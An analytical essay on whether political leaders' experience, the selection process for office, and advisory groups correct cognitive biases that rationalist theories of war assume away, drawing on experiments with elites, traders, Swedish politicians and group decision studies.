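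Refusing a low offer makes more sense for someone who expects to bargain again. Suppose a negotiator will divide $100 with the same partner ten times. If she accepts $20 each time, she ends up with $200. If she refuses the first $20 and the partner then offers $40 in each of the other nine rounds, she gets $360. Refusing pays only if the partner knows who refused and responds by raising the next offer.

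The experiment met neither condition, because it was anonymous and matched each player with a different person for each game. But people may have brought habits from their work into the laboratory. In UC Merced's article *Study*, LeVeck said that experienced negotiators learn over their careers that making fair offers and rejecting low ones benefits them. Within the elite sample, people with more years of experience offered more and demanded more.

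The more experienced elites also tended to be older, so LeVeck and colleagues checked whether older people in general demand more. Their estimates imply that a 60-year-old would demand about $17 more than a 30-year-old among the elites, and about $3 more in the online sample. Aging alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the result. People may learn to demand more through practice, or those who accept poor deals may be less likely to stay in such jobs. The researchers tested everyone only once, so they can't separate these explanations.

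The small stakes are another reason for caution. The researchers paid out only one randomly chosen game, so refusing $20 meant giving up a small chance of $20, which was trivial for most of the elites. LeVeck and colleagues found no link between income and demands after controlling for age, but two-thirds of the elites who reported their income were in the top category, which left little variation to study.

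A responder may also dislike an unfair division enough to give up money to avoid it, in which case refusing is consistent with what she wants. Her motive could be fairness, spite or social custom, and the game doesn't show which. Refusing $20 is a mistake for a person who wants only money from a single game. A rationalist theory of war requires only that leaders pursue consistent goals based on sensible beliefs, and fairness could be one of those goals.

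It would still make some wars harder to avoid. Suppose that state A has an 80 percent chance of beating state B, and that war would cost each side 0.1 of the territory's value. A will settle for 0.7 of the territory or more, and B would be materially better off accepting any share above 0.1 than fighting. If B's leader refuses to accept less than 0.25, the students' average minimum in the ultimatum game, A can still get 0.75, so the two sides can agree. If B's leader insists on 0.31, the elites' average, A can get only 0.69 and prefers to fight.

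The averages come from a game between equals and may not carry over to a negotiation between a strong state and a weak one. Leaders might consider a smaller share fair if their army is weaker. Elites' higher offers may also offset much of the effect of their higher minimum demands. On average, their offers exceeded their minimum demands by about $12, compared with $14 among students, though averages can't show how many individual bargains would have failed.

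LeVeck and colleagues see the same concern with fairness in climate negotiations. Diplomats have rejected a uniform global price on emissions because it would heavily burden developing countries that did less to cause climate change. The researchers argue that even a very unequal agreement would probably leave nearly all countries better off than no agreement. But a government that expects further talks may also be holding out for better terms, so the negotiations don't show whether diplomats are putting fairness ahead of national interest.

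### More strategic without being less biased

A leader can be good at strategic reasoning, which means anticipating other people's choices, and still be biased, meaning that the leader's own beliefs or choices fall short of a rational standard. The reverse is also possible.

Suppose that, on the evidence, A has an even chance of winning a war, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the territory by fighting. A's leader puts her chance at 0.65, so she will accept no less than 0.55 of the territory. She also understands B's leader perfectly. If he reads the evidence correctly, he will concede up to 0.6, and she can ask for nearly that much and get it. If he is also overconfident and will concede only 0.5, she can foresee his refusal just as accurately, but she will still prefer war to anything he would accept, because knowing what he will do doesn't correct her estimate of her own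 army.

Strategic reasoning could help a leader if she asked why her rival was so confident and treated his refusal as evidence that she had overrated her chances. But a strategic leader also knows that rivals bluff, which gives her a defensible reason to dismiss the refusal. Whether she learns from it depends on how fairly she judges the evidence, and motivated reasoning distorts that judgment.

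The opposite combination is also dangerous, because a leader who estimates the military balance correctly might still fail to see that mobilizing troops for defense will look like preparation for an attack. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite the political scientist Robert Jervis, who suggested that some Cold War hostility arose because leaders failed to anticipate how others would respond to their actions. More strategic leaders might avoid this kind of error even if they were as overconfident as anyone else.

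Elites' better results in the guessing game therefore support only part of the elite objection. They suggest that experienced people are more likely to consider an opponent's position before acting, as rationalist theories assume. They are not evidence that these people estimate their chances of victory more accurately. To test that, a researcher would have to compare their estimates with the outcomes.

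## When experience removes a bias

The elite objection rests partly on the claim that years of practice make people more rational. Most experiments on politicians and officials test each person once, so they can't separate the effects of a career from differences that existed before it began. The main evidence about learning comes from traders, managers, doctors and players. Practice removes some biases in these groups but can make others worse, and people often fail to apply what they learned in one setting to another.

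### Six traits and the people behind them

For their 2013 survey, Hafner-Burton and colleagues listed 18 traits that could affect political decisions. They discussed six in detail because they had found some evidence that experienced people differ from novices on them. The table gives the direction of each difference and the main groups that supplied the evidence.

| Trait | With more experience | Main evidence |
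|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | Weaker | Traders of sports collectibles |
| Looking ahead in repeated games | Possibly further | People who repeat a laboratory game |
| Anticipating other players | Better | People trained in game theory, American business and policy elites |
| Use of rules of thumb | Better | Doctors, Chinese managers |
| Overconfidence | Stronger | Football executives, chess grandmasters, experts in many fields |
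| Cooperation | Possibly stronger | Swiss pilots |

Experience brings people closer to the theory's rational actor on the first four traits, but it also makes them more overconfident. For example, chess grandmasters were more likely than novices to overestimate how many moves they could remember.

Cooperation is harder to classify. The pilots played a trust game, in which one player passes some money to another, the researcher multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. If both care only about the money from this one game, the second player will return nothing, so the first should pass nothing. The pilots passed more to fellow pilots than students passed to each other, and they got more back. By the narrow standard, they departed further from the theory than students did, like the elites in the ultimatum game. But the pilots were less trusting when they played with students,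 and a rival head of state is more like a stranger than a colleague.

Few of the people in the last column make political decisions. The exceptions are the policy elites who played the guessing game, the political experts in Tetlock's forecasting study and, to some extent, the Chinese managers. This matters because evidence such as that on doctors concerns routine cases, which a president in a crisis seldom faces. According to the survey, expert doctors diagnose routine cases by applying a few rules to the symptoms, while novices keep many possibilities open and get no better results.

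The six traits are also not a fair sample of biases, because Hafner-Burton and colleagues chose traits that showed a difference. They found no evidence either way for most of the traits that psychologists study. We therefore can't conclude that experience helps in four cases out of six. Their claim that experience makes people weigh the future more consistently has little support. They cite a 1997 paper by the economist David Laibson, which presents a mathematical model of saving and does not compare experts with novices.

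### North Korea in 2002 and 2006

Hafner-Burton and colleagues compared two confrontations between the United States and North Korea to show how experience might matter in a real crisis. In 2002, American intelligence indicated that North Korea was secretly exploring uranium enrichment, in breach of a 1994 agreement under which it received fuel oil. The Bush administration confronted the regime and stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled international inspectors, threatened to restart a reactor that could supply plutonium, and left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Outside experts had thought this response likely, but the administration seemed to have no plan for it.

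In October 2006, North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon. This was a more serious challenge, but the administration revived talks among six countries and resolved a dispute over North Korean money frozen in a Macau bank. Two agreements in 2007 gave North Korea concessions in exchange for steps toward dismantling the reactor.

Most of the senior American officials in 2006 had been through the 2002 crisis, and the North Korean leadership had not changed. Hafner-Burton and colleagues argued that experience had made the Americans less inclined to gamble when facing losses, more likely to think several moves ahead, and better at predicting their opponent. In their view, fatigue from the Iraq War could explain why the administration became less belligerent but not why it negotiated more.

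Two cases can't isolate the effect of experience, because too much else changed between them. Colin Powell had left, and the State Department and its professional negotiators had taken over most of the policy. North Korea also had a bomb, which made war with it more dangerous. The more harm a war would do, the wider the range of deals both sides would prefer to fighting, so a rational newcomer might also have chosen to talk. The officials had also seen the 2002 policy fail. They could have learned that threats did not work on North Korea while remaining as averse to losses as before in every other decision.

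The survey's measure of experience is also a problem. It counts an official as experienced in 2006 mainly for having been in office in 2002, so almost anyone who stayed would qualify. It also uses experience to explain opposite kinds of behavior. In 2002, some officials who already knew North Korea better than their colleagues did, such as John Bolton, pushed for an even harsher response, including regime change. Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest that experience may have made these officials overconfident. If experience can explain both caution and aggression, neither can count against the theory. A proper test would need to predict which effect will dominate and check that prediction in many crises.

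Hafner-Burton and colleagues call the comparison suggestive rather than definitive. They also relied heavily on the memoirs of the people involved, who knew how the two crises had turned out and had reputations to protect.

### Collectors who learned to trade

The strongest evidence that practice removes a bias comes from the economist John List, who ran experiments at a real market for sports collectibles. He tested the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more because one owns it. Economists usually attribute it to loss aversion, because giving up the object feels like a loss.

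List gave each participant one of two collectibles at random and offered to swap it for the other. About half the participants should receive the object they like less, whatever their tastes, so about half should swap if there is no endowment effect. For example, if 80 percent of people prefer a signed photograph to an old ticket, about 40 percent of participants should prefer the photograph but hold the ticket, and about 10 percent should prefer the ticket but hold the photograph.

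Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that 44 percent of the experienced traders swapped, compared with 22 to 25 percent of the novices. The experienced traders swapped at close to the rational rate, while the novices passed up about half the swaps they should have wanted.

This comparison alone doesn't prove that trading changed anyone, because people who part easily with their possessions may be more likely to become traders. A later study avoided this problem by giving inexperienced people incentives to trade on eBay for two months. Their endowment effect shrank, and their brain activity began to resemble that of experienced traders, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. List was one of the researchers, so the study doesn't independently confirm his earlier work. But it is better evidence of learning than any comparison between politicians and students, because the researchers created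 the difference in experience.

It is less clear what the traders had learned. Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”*, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty that could discourage a swap. Choice uncertainty is doubt about which object one prefers. Trade uncertainty is doubt about the exchange itself, such as whether the other person is hiding a defect. They suspected that trade uncertainty mattered more.

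An experienced trader may have learned that swapping is safe while remaining as averse to losses as anyone else. That lesson would be of little use to a leader negotiating over territory, because exchanges between hostile states are often unsafe. Neither side can guarantee that it will keep its promises, which is known as the commitment problem.

List reported in 2004 that market experience also reduced the endowment effect for everyday goods such as mugs and chocolate bars, so his traders had learned something more general than the prices of collectibles. But swapping a mug for a chocolate bar is still a simple exchange with a known result, and it resembles a trader's usual work much more than a war resembles a politician's.

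### Professional traders and frequent losses

Michael Haigh and John List (2005) found the opposite in professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade. They tested for myopic loss aversion, which combines loss aversion with a habit of judging results over too short a period.

Checking results less often can lead a person who dislikes losses to accept a bet she would otherwise refuse. Suppose she feels a loss of $1 as strongly as a gain of $1.80, and can bet on a coin toss that wins $15 or loses $10. She feels the $10 loss as strongly as an $18 gain, so one toss is worth 7.5 − 9 = −1.5 to her, and she refuses. If she commits to two tosses and looks only at the total, she has a one-quarter chance of winning $30, a one-half chance of winning $5 and a one-quarter chance of losing $20, which she feels as strongly as a gain of $36. The two tosses together are worth 7.5 + 2.5 − 9 = 1, so she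 accepts. She dislikes losses just as much in both cases, but she sees fewer of them when she looks less often.

In the experiment, some participants placed a bet and saw the result in every round, while others had to commit to several rounds at a time. Both students and professional traders bet more when they saw results less often, and the difference was larger for the traders.

This result weakens the case for the elite objection because Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite Haigh and List as evidence that experience makes people less averse to losses. That study of professionals points in the opposite direction, although evidence from the market for collectibles does support their claim.

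The two findings are compatible because one concerns giving up a possession and the other concerns betting. Practice could reduce the first bias and increase the second. Professional traders watch prices all day, so they may have learned to treat every movement as a gain or a loss. A minister who reads casualty figures every morning could develop the same habit.

### Skills that stay with the job

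In a 1999 study by David Cooper and colleagues, Chinese managers and students played a game modeled on relations between state firms and central planners. If a manager reveals how much a factory can produce, planners may raise its target the next year, so the manager has a reason to hide its capacity. This resembles the problem of private information between states. According to Hafner-Burton and colleagues, the experienced managers played more strategically than the students throughout, and their advantage was greatest in the decisions most like their real work.

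The managers had brought a skill from work into the laboratory. Researchers disagree about whether professional athletes can do the same. A penalty taker in football has to be unpredictable, and game theory can be used to calculate how often he should shoot each way. Suppose he scores 50 percent of the time if he and the goalkeeper both go left, 70 percent if both go right, and 90 percent if they go different ways. If he shoots left with probability q, he scores 90 − 40q percent of the time against a keeper who dives left and 70 + 20q percent against one who dives right. These are equal when q is one-third, so at that rate he scores about 77 percent of the time whatever the keeper does. At any other rate, a keeper who noticed could make him score less often.

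Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij (2008) found that in a laboratory game structured like a penalty kick, professional footballers chose their moves in close to the proportions that game theory predicts, while students did not. Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley (2010) then ran similar games with professional footballers, poker players and bridge players, and found little sign that the players followed the theory.

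A defender of the elite objection could cite the second result to argue that politicians who fail a framing test may still decide well in office, since professionals can fail a laboratory version of a task they do well at work. But if skill is so closely tied to its usual setting, politicians can learn little about war from their careers.

Hafner-Burton and colleagues' example of poor transfer is the Go players who barely beat novices at a related game. Their source is a 1975 study by Marc Eisenstadt and Yaakov Kareev, which other researchers describe differently. Rattermann and Epstein (1995), in *Skilled like a Person*, cite it for the finding that players remember the same arrangement of pieces differently depending on which game they think it comes from. Burmeister, Saito and colleagues, in *Memory Performance of Master Go Players*, describe it as a study of how players mentally represent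 problems. Neither description includes a contest between experts and novices, so the example is less secure than it appears in the survey.

The finding about memory still suggests that experts' knowledge is tied to a particular game. In the experiments by Burmeister and colleagues, one Go master said he remembered a sequence of moves by turning it into a story. Such stories can mislead when the game changes. George W. Bush compared North Korea's leader to a child who throws food on the floor for attention, and said the United States was tired of picking it up. Ignoring a child's tantrum may work, but North Korea could respond to being ignored by building a bomb.

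Some skills seem to be more general. Rattermann and Epstein had eight students play three simple board games against an expert computer program. The four who needed fewer rounds overall used a wider range of principles and anticipated their opponent's moves, while the other four mostly reacted. Two of the better players, and none of the others, mastered one of the games, a version of tic-tac-toe in which three in a row loses. The groups were tiny, and the experiment doesn't show where the better players got their principles. But the findings fit the results of the guessing game, in which experienced elites were more likely than students to think about their opponents in a task that few of them could have practiced.

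### What makes experience instructive

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to agree on when an expert's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of judgment, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose quick decisions often turned out well. They settled on two conditions. The same signs must usually precede the same results, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback, which lets the expert notice mistakes and work out what caused them.

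A trader in collectibles meets both conditions. She makes many similar exchanges and soon learns what her new card will sell for. Professional financial traders get feedback even faster, but much of that feedback is noise because price movements are so irregular. This may be why their experience did not protect them from myopic loss aversion. Kahneman and Klein thought long-range political forecasting did not meet the first condition, which fits the poor record of Tetlock's experts. Kahneman and Klein also warned that people can feel just as sure of an intuition when these conditions are absent.

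Even where both conditions hold, long service may not be enough to remove a bias. The psychologist Anders Ericsson (2006) argued that doing routine work well may bring no further improvement. He held that people get better by deliberately trying to change particular aspects of their performance, which a busy minister has little time to do.

Crisis diplomacy meets neither condition well, because crises are rare and differ from one another. Even a long-serving leader sees only a few. Suppose an overconfident leader puts his chance of success at 70 percent in each of three crises, when the true chance is 50 percent. He still has an even chance of succeeding at least twice, which is about what he expected, and his record would then give him no reason to doubt himself. A weather forecaster with the same bias would notice it within a few months.

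The results also come late. The 2007 agreements with North Korea looked like progress, but the strategy eventually failed. By the time a policy's effects are clear, the officials responsible may have left office, and many other events will have influenced the outcome.

Leaders also never see the result of the option they rejected. The Bush administration could not find out what North Korea would have done in 2002 if the oil shipments had continued. In the bargaining model, a leader who settles for 0.55 of the territory never learns whether her rival would have conceded 0.6. A leader who overrates his army, fights at even odds and wins will probably conclude that he was right, even if he could have done better without fighting. By contrast, a card trader who turns down an offer can see what the same card sells for at the next table.

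Feedback can even reinforce an error. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed unusually good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with his fingers and did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. Similarly, a leader who expects an attack and mobilizes against it can provoke the war he predicted, then treat the war as proof of his good judgment.

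Some parts of a diplomat's work offer much better conditions for learning. She may propose wording to her counterparts hundreds of times a year and hear within hours whether they accept it. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals often have skill in some tasks and none in others, without knowing which are which. An experienced negotiator could therefore be excellent at judging what a rival delegation will sign but no better than a novice at judging whether an ultimatum will lead to war.

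## What the route to office selects for

Leaders could be less biased than the public without having learned from experience, if biased people tend to drop out on the way to high office. This is the selection half of the elite objection that Copeland and others have made. Selection can work without the prompt feedback that crisis diplomacy rarely provides, but only if contests for office penalize bias.

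Suppose 100 people want a party's nomination, half of them are prone to the sunk-cost effect, and the party picks the 20 best speakers. If the bias is unrelated to speaking well, about 10 of the 20 nominees will have it, the same share as before. If people who never abandon a failing cause also give better speeches, the share will rise.

### What each contest rewards

Parties usually choose candidates before voters do. *Who Becomes a Politician?*, a study of Swedish politicians by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), suggests that parties watch their members compete to produce good arguments and policy proposals, and promote those who do well. This rewards intelligence and persuasiveness. But someone who argues well may use that skill to defend a mistaken belief, as the politicians in Christensen and Moynihan's experiment seemed to do when they had to justify themselves.

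In elections, voters also judge the candidates. Swedes rank politicians' competence among their top three reasons for choosing a party, along with ideology and particular issues. But voters mostly see speeches and results, and can't easily tell whether a candidate is prone to framing effects.

Politicians' promotion depends on how well they perform in lower offices, where the work may have little to do with war. Of the Swedish members of parliament elected in 2010, 72 percent had previously won a seat on a municipal council. These councils are mainly responsible for schools, child care, care of the elderly and local infrastructure.

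An autocrat who misjudges his generals may soon be overthrown, so those who survive are probably good at spotting threats at home. That skill may not extend to judging foreign governments. Saddam Hussein held power for more than two decades but misread the United States before the Iraq War.

### The test scores of Swedish politicians

Sweden has unusually good data on political selection because its army tested nearly all young men. Dal Bó and colleagues linked these tests to records of everyone who ran for municipal or national office between 1982 and 2010. The cognitive test, much like an IQ test, measured problem solving and verbal, numerical and spatial ability. Psychologists then interviewed men with at least a middling score and rated their leadership potential on traits such as perseverance and stress tolerance. The table shows average scores on the army's scale from 1 to 9, for men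 born between 1951 and 1980.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Nominated but not elected | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Municipal councillors | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Scores rise with each level of office. The average member of parliament scored 0.84 standard deviations above the population mean on the cognitive test, which is higher than about 80 percent of men. Nearly all the men took the tests at 18 or 19, so time in office can't explain the differences. This makes the study much better evidence of selection than a comparison between politicians and students.

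Family privilege doesn't explain most of the differences either. Councillors also outscored their brothers, and on the cognitive test that gap was 70 percent as large as the gap between councillors and the population.

Much of the selection seems to happen inside the parties. Each party ranks its candidates on a list, and few candidates have won a seat because voters' individual preferences moved them ahead of others. The candidates at the top of the lists had the highest scores, and this pattern appeared stronger where elections were more competitive. In Finland, voters choose individual candidates. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues, 2025) also used conscripts' test scores there, and found that unsuccessful candidates outscored the population and that elected politicians scored higher still.

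These findings support the claim that politicians are unusually able, at least in two Nordic democracies. They don't show that politicians are less biased, because the armies' tests didn't measure framing effects or overconfidence.

### Which biases fall with ability

Intelligence and freedom from bias are less closely related than one might expect. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) illustrates this with a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 pence, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the pair £1.20. The correct answer is 5 pence. Large numbers of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, although they could easily have done the arithmetic.

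*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports seven studies in which many of the classic biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included framing effects, the sunk-cost effect and myside bias, a close relative of motivated reasoning.

In a further experiment, Stanovich and West found that other biases did decline with ability. One was denominator neglect, such as preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 in 10 because eight winning tickets seem better than one. Another was belief bias, which is accepting a faulty argument because its conclusion is believable. A third was probability matching, such as guessing red 70 percent of the time when a light is red 70 percent of the time. This strategy is right in 58 percent of cases, whereas always guessing red is right in 70 percent.

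Ability may help less with framing because nothing in a typical experiment warns participants that they are about to make an error. The psychologists LeBoeuf and Shafir found that people who enjoy thinking hard were as susceptible as other participants to the first frame they saw, but were more consistent when shown the same problem in the other frame. Enjoying thought is not the same as intelligence, but the result suggests that careful thinkers correct a framing effect mainly when they have a chance to notice it. A leader who receives a single briefing may not get that chance.

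Researchers disagree about how much these biases depend on ability. *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, a study of financial expectations in Britain, cites experiments in which more intelligent people were less prone to overconfidence, framing effects and the sunk-cost fallacy. Mandel and Kapler (2018), in *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making*, argue that much of the apparent conflict over framing arises because some samples are too small to detect a weak relationship. They think a reflective style of thinking reduces framing effects, but only slightly, and that ability also has only small effects on similar tasks.

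Stanovich and West report correlations of about 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on tasks involving probability and scientific reasoning. If selection works only through ability, a group's expected advantage on such a task is its advantage in ability multiplied by the correlation. By this rough calculation, Swedish members of parliament, whose ability is 0.84 standard deviations above the average man's, would do better than him on these tasks by about 0.17 to 0.29 standard deviations. Even at the upper end, nearly four in ten of them would do worse than the average man. For a bias that is uncorrelated with intelligence, their expected advantage would be zero.

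This fits the direct evidence that framing affected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel about as much as it affected citizens. Selection for ability could reduce overconfidence, if the experiments cited in the British study are right. But contests for office may also select directly for overconfidence.

### Races that attract the overconfident

People have to decide to run before anyone can elect them. Suppose running for a certain kind of office is worthwhile only if the chance of winning is above 30 percent. A thousand people consider it, and each would have a 20 percent chance. Nine hundred of them estimate this correctly and stay out. The other hundred think their chance is 40 percent and run, in twenty races of five candidates each. All twenty winners are overconfident, although only a tenth of the original group was.

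In this example, overconfidence determined who ran but didn't help anyone beat a rival, so neither voters nor parties had to find it attractive. The result changes if stronger candidates are available. Suppose another fifty people have a true chance of 40 percent and know it. They also run, in a larger set of races, and about twenty of them win. Half of the forty winners are now well calibrated, but the overconfident are still heavily overrepresented.

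A party can weaken this effect by recruiting capable people who underrate themselves. Some candidates know their chances are poor and run anyway, because they want publicity for a cause or would value the office more than other people do. A long-shot campaign therefore does not prove that the candidate is overconfident.

### When overconfidence pays

Overconfidence may also benefit the person who has it. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, Johnson and Fowler (2009) modeled two individuals who each decide whether to claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Each individual claims the resource if they think they are stronger than their rival. But they misjudge their rival's strength by a fixed amount, equally likely to be too high or too low. Overconfident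 individuals also overrate their own strength.

Suppose that r is 10, c is 4, and everyone misjudges rivals by 2 points of strength. Compare Anna, who knows her own strength, with Olga, who is equally strong but overrates herself by 2 points. Each faces an unbiased rival. Olga's bias changes her results only in two situations:

- **She is stronger than her rival by less than 2 points.** Say the difference is 1 point. Anna sees herself as either 3 points ahead or 1 point behind, so she makes a claim only half the time. Olga always does. The rival also makes a claim half the time, so each claim by the stronger woman brings 10 minus an average fighting cost of 2. Olga earns 8 on average and Anna earns 4.
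- **She is weaker than her rival by between 2 and 4 points.** Say the difference is 3 points. Anna never makes a claim and earns nothing. Olga makes one half the time, always meets resistance and loses 4, for an average of −2.

Olga gains 4 in the first situation and loses 2 in the second, so if the two are equally common, her overconfidence leaves her better off than Anna. If fighting cost 8 instead, Olga would gain 3 and lose 4, and Anna would do better. In general, the gain is r/2 − c/4 and the loss is c/2. These are equal when r is 1.5 times c.

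Johnson and Fowler found the same threshold in their full model. When r/c is above 3/2, the only stable population is one in which everyone overrates themselves by exactly the size of the error they make about rivals. Between 1/3 and 3/2, a mixture of overconfident and underconfident individuals is stable, and an unbiased population is stable only if errors about rivals are small. Below 1/3, underconfidence prevails. When the errors varied in size along a normal curve, overconfidence prevailed at any ratio above about 0.7.

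Overconfidence can persist in this model because a newcomer with an accurate view of herself would give up too many prizes she could have won. Bluffing plays no part, because rivals can't see how confident anyone is. Johnson and Fowler argue that the bias could spread through imitation and learning as well as through genes. It might be beneficial on average even though people notice it mainly when it causes a disaster. The model also predicts stronger biases where rivals are harder to judge, and the researchers expect overconfidence to be especially common in international relations.

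A rationalist can object that accurate beliefs do badly here only because the individuals follow a rule of claiming the prize whenever they think they are stronger, without considering how valuable it is or how much a fight would harm them. Someone who weighed both could make the same bold claims while judging her own strength accurately. Johnson and Fowler accept that their rule imitates this calculation, and suggest that evolution may have favored overconfidence because it is simpler than calculating.

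The model doesn't include elections, but it offers a possible explanation of how political careers could favor a level of confidence that is dangerous in war. Candidates often have little to lose in an election. In Swedish municipal elections, the vast majority of individual campaigns cost less than $600, and the party or outside donors usually pay. A state loses far more by fighting a war, relative to what it can win. Someone whose confidence helped them in many elections may bring the same confidence to a decision about war.

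Selection for ability and selection for overconfidence could offset each other. The NATO officials in Friedman's surveys knew more than an online sample but were about equally overconfident. That result is consistent with such an offset, but it could have other explanations.

### Leaders' backgrounds and their wars

For *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), the political scientists Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis compared national leaders' backgrounds with their records of conflict. According to *Studying Leaders and Elites* (Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, 2019), the most war-prone leaders were those with military training but no combat experience. Such leaders may consider themselves military experts without having faced the dangers of war. Former rebels were also more likely to start international disputes. Higher education made no difference to conflict, which casts some doubt on the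 idea that selecting abler leaders would make war less likely.

The risk of conflict also rose with a leader's age. Horowitz and his coauthors attributed this to older leaders wanting to secure a legacy in the time they had left. However, Philip Potter found that American presidents became less likely to enter violent conflicts as their terms went on, perhaps because they had learned from experience. Age and experience increase together, so their effects are hard to measure separately.

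Krcmaric and colleagues describe several obstacles to inferring cause from such patterns. A country may choose a former soldier because war already seems likely, in which case the soldier's background didn't cause the war. People also choose many of their own experiences. Someone who joins a rebellion was probably already more willing than most to take risks, so fighting as a rebel may not have changed them.

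Some researchers avoid part of the problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths is close to random, although the choice of successor is not. Others compare narrow winners with narrow losers, but very close elections for national leader are rare.

Rebellion may make people willing to take risks or attract those who already are. The difference matters less for the selection argument, because either way this route to power produces leaders who take more risks than most, contrary to Fearon's assumption that few leaders seek risk. But people can take risks without being biased, and the historical records can't show whether these leaders were biased too. A former rebel who starts a dispute may know that the odds are poor and accept them. Or he may be misjudging the odds, as he did when he first took up arms and won anyway.

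## Whether advisers, groups and institutions correct a leader's biases

A leader who misjudges the odds of a war usually has ministers, generals and analysts advising him, and the state could still act rationally if they caught his errors. Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, notes that rationalists usually leave individual biases out of their theories because they expect the biases to cancel out or institutions to filter them. This assumption is reasonable for only some errors.

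### When averaging removes an error

Suppose ten analysts estimate the chance of winning a war, and the government uses their average. If some guess too high and others too low for unrelated reasons, their errors largely cancel out. But averaging doesn't help if all ten overrate the army because they read the same flattering report.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let each judge's error be zero on average, with a variance (average squared error) of 1, and let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors. When r is 0 the errors are unrelated, and when r is 1 they are identical. The errors of n judges add up to a total with variance n + n(n − 1)r, because each judge contributes 1 and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes r. Dividing the total by n to get the average divides its variance by n², which leaves

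r + (1 − r)/n

Adding judges shrinks the second term but not the first. With ten judges, the variance falls to 0.1 if r is 0, but only to 0.55 if r is 0.5. Two independent judges would do better, with a variance of 0.5, and at r = 0.5 even a thousand judges would not bring the variance below that. Ten copies of one AI model that made identical errors would do no better than a single copy.

Adding one outsider can reduce the variance of a group's judgment more than adding any number of like-minded colleagues. Suppose an eleventh judge joins the group of ten and is no more accurate than the others, but makes errors unrelated to theirs. If all eleven count equally, the variance falls to about 0.46. If the outsider gets as much weight as the other ten together, it falls to about 0.39.

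The formula leaves out any bias that pushes people in the same direction on average. If a government's analysts overestimate its chance of winning by 0.25 on average, their combined estimate will be about 0.25 too high however many it consults. Many laboratory biases work this way. In the disease problem, the loss frame made both politicians and citizens more willing to gamble. Ministers who read the same briefing paper also see the same frame.

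Governments also tend to discuss a decision rather than average separate estimates, and discussion can make errors more alike. Saunders cites research on group polarization, in which deliberation moves a group further in the direction its members already leaned on average, partly because most of the arguments they hear favor that side. She also cites a study of corporate boards, in which polarization over acquisitions was weaker when directors with minority views had more acquisition experience. This suggests that a dissenter may help more if colleagues have reason to take her seriously.

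### Group discussion and hawkish biases

In *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022), Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne tested whether groups correct hawkish biases, which make people readier to choose force. Their three large experiments compared groups with people who decided alone. The participants were members of the public taking part online, not officials.

One hawkish bias is a preference for gambling over accepting a sure loss. Another is reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an opponent made it. A government with this bias might reject a division of territory that it would have accepted from a neutral mediator, and so miss a deal inside the bargaining range. The intentionality bias is a tendency to see harm as deliberate, which might lead a leader to treat a stray missile as an attack.

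Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues found that groups were as susceptible to the biases as individuals. Neither a hierarchical structure, like a president with advisers, nor a horizontal one, with members deciding as equals, significantly reduced the biases. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. The similar level of bias is to be expected if people of different backgrounds share the same bias, because mixing them then adds no one who lacks it.

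These results weaken the argument that the biases psychologists find in individuals cancel out in groups. A nonsignificant reduction in bias doesn't rule out a small real effect, but the rationalist argument depends on groups correcting bias reliably.

A cabinet might not behave like these groups, because ministers know each other, have staff to check facts, and may have spent years arguing about the same country. Kertzer's earlier comparison of elites and the public gives some reason to expect similar responses to the same treatment, but it covered individuals rather than groups. Knowing each other well could make ministers more willing to speak frankly or more reluctant to upset a consensus.

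Advisers probably influence what real governments decide. In a talk, Kertzer (2022) presented a dataset of 2,881 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. He and his coauthors estimated the hawkishness of 1,073 decision makers and argued that advisers' readiness to use force shapes state behavior, even though the president has the final say. Hawkishness is not in itself a bias, but an adviser influential enough to correct a president's mistake could also introduce one.

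### Experienced advisers under an inexperienced president

Saunders argues that experienced advisers can't make up for a leader's inexperience in foreign policy, although American presidential candidates who know little about it often promise to surround themselves with people who know more. By experience she means knowledge of foreign policy itself, not skill at running an organization. Experienced advisers may be overconfident, and in her account the leader has to know enough to notice.

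A leader who understands a subject asks better questions, and advisers who expect those questions check their own work first. Saunders cites research by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock in which people were more likely to criticize their own reasoning in advance when they expected to answer to a powerful, well-informed audience. If the politicians in Christensen and Moynihan's experiment imagined answering to voters rather than experts, this may help explain why asking them to justify themselves backfired.

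A president's inexperience also gives his advisers more power, because if he can't judge a complicated plan, he has to rely on those who can, even after they have briefed him. Advisers decide which problems to investigate, and if they are overconfident, they may investigate too little because they trust their first impression. An inexperienced president may keep strong dissenters at a distance, because a public disagreement with a famous adviser would draw attention to his inexperience. If he prefers proposals that sound certain, his advisers have a reason to leave out their doubts.

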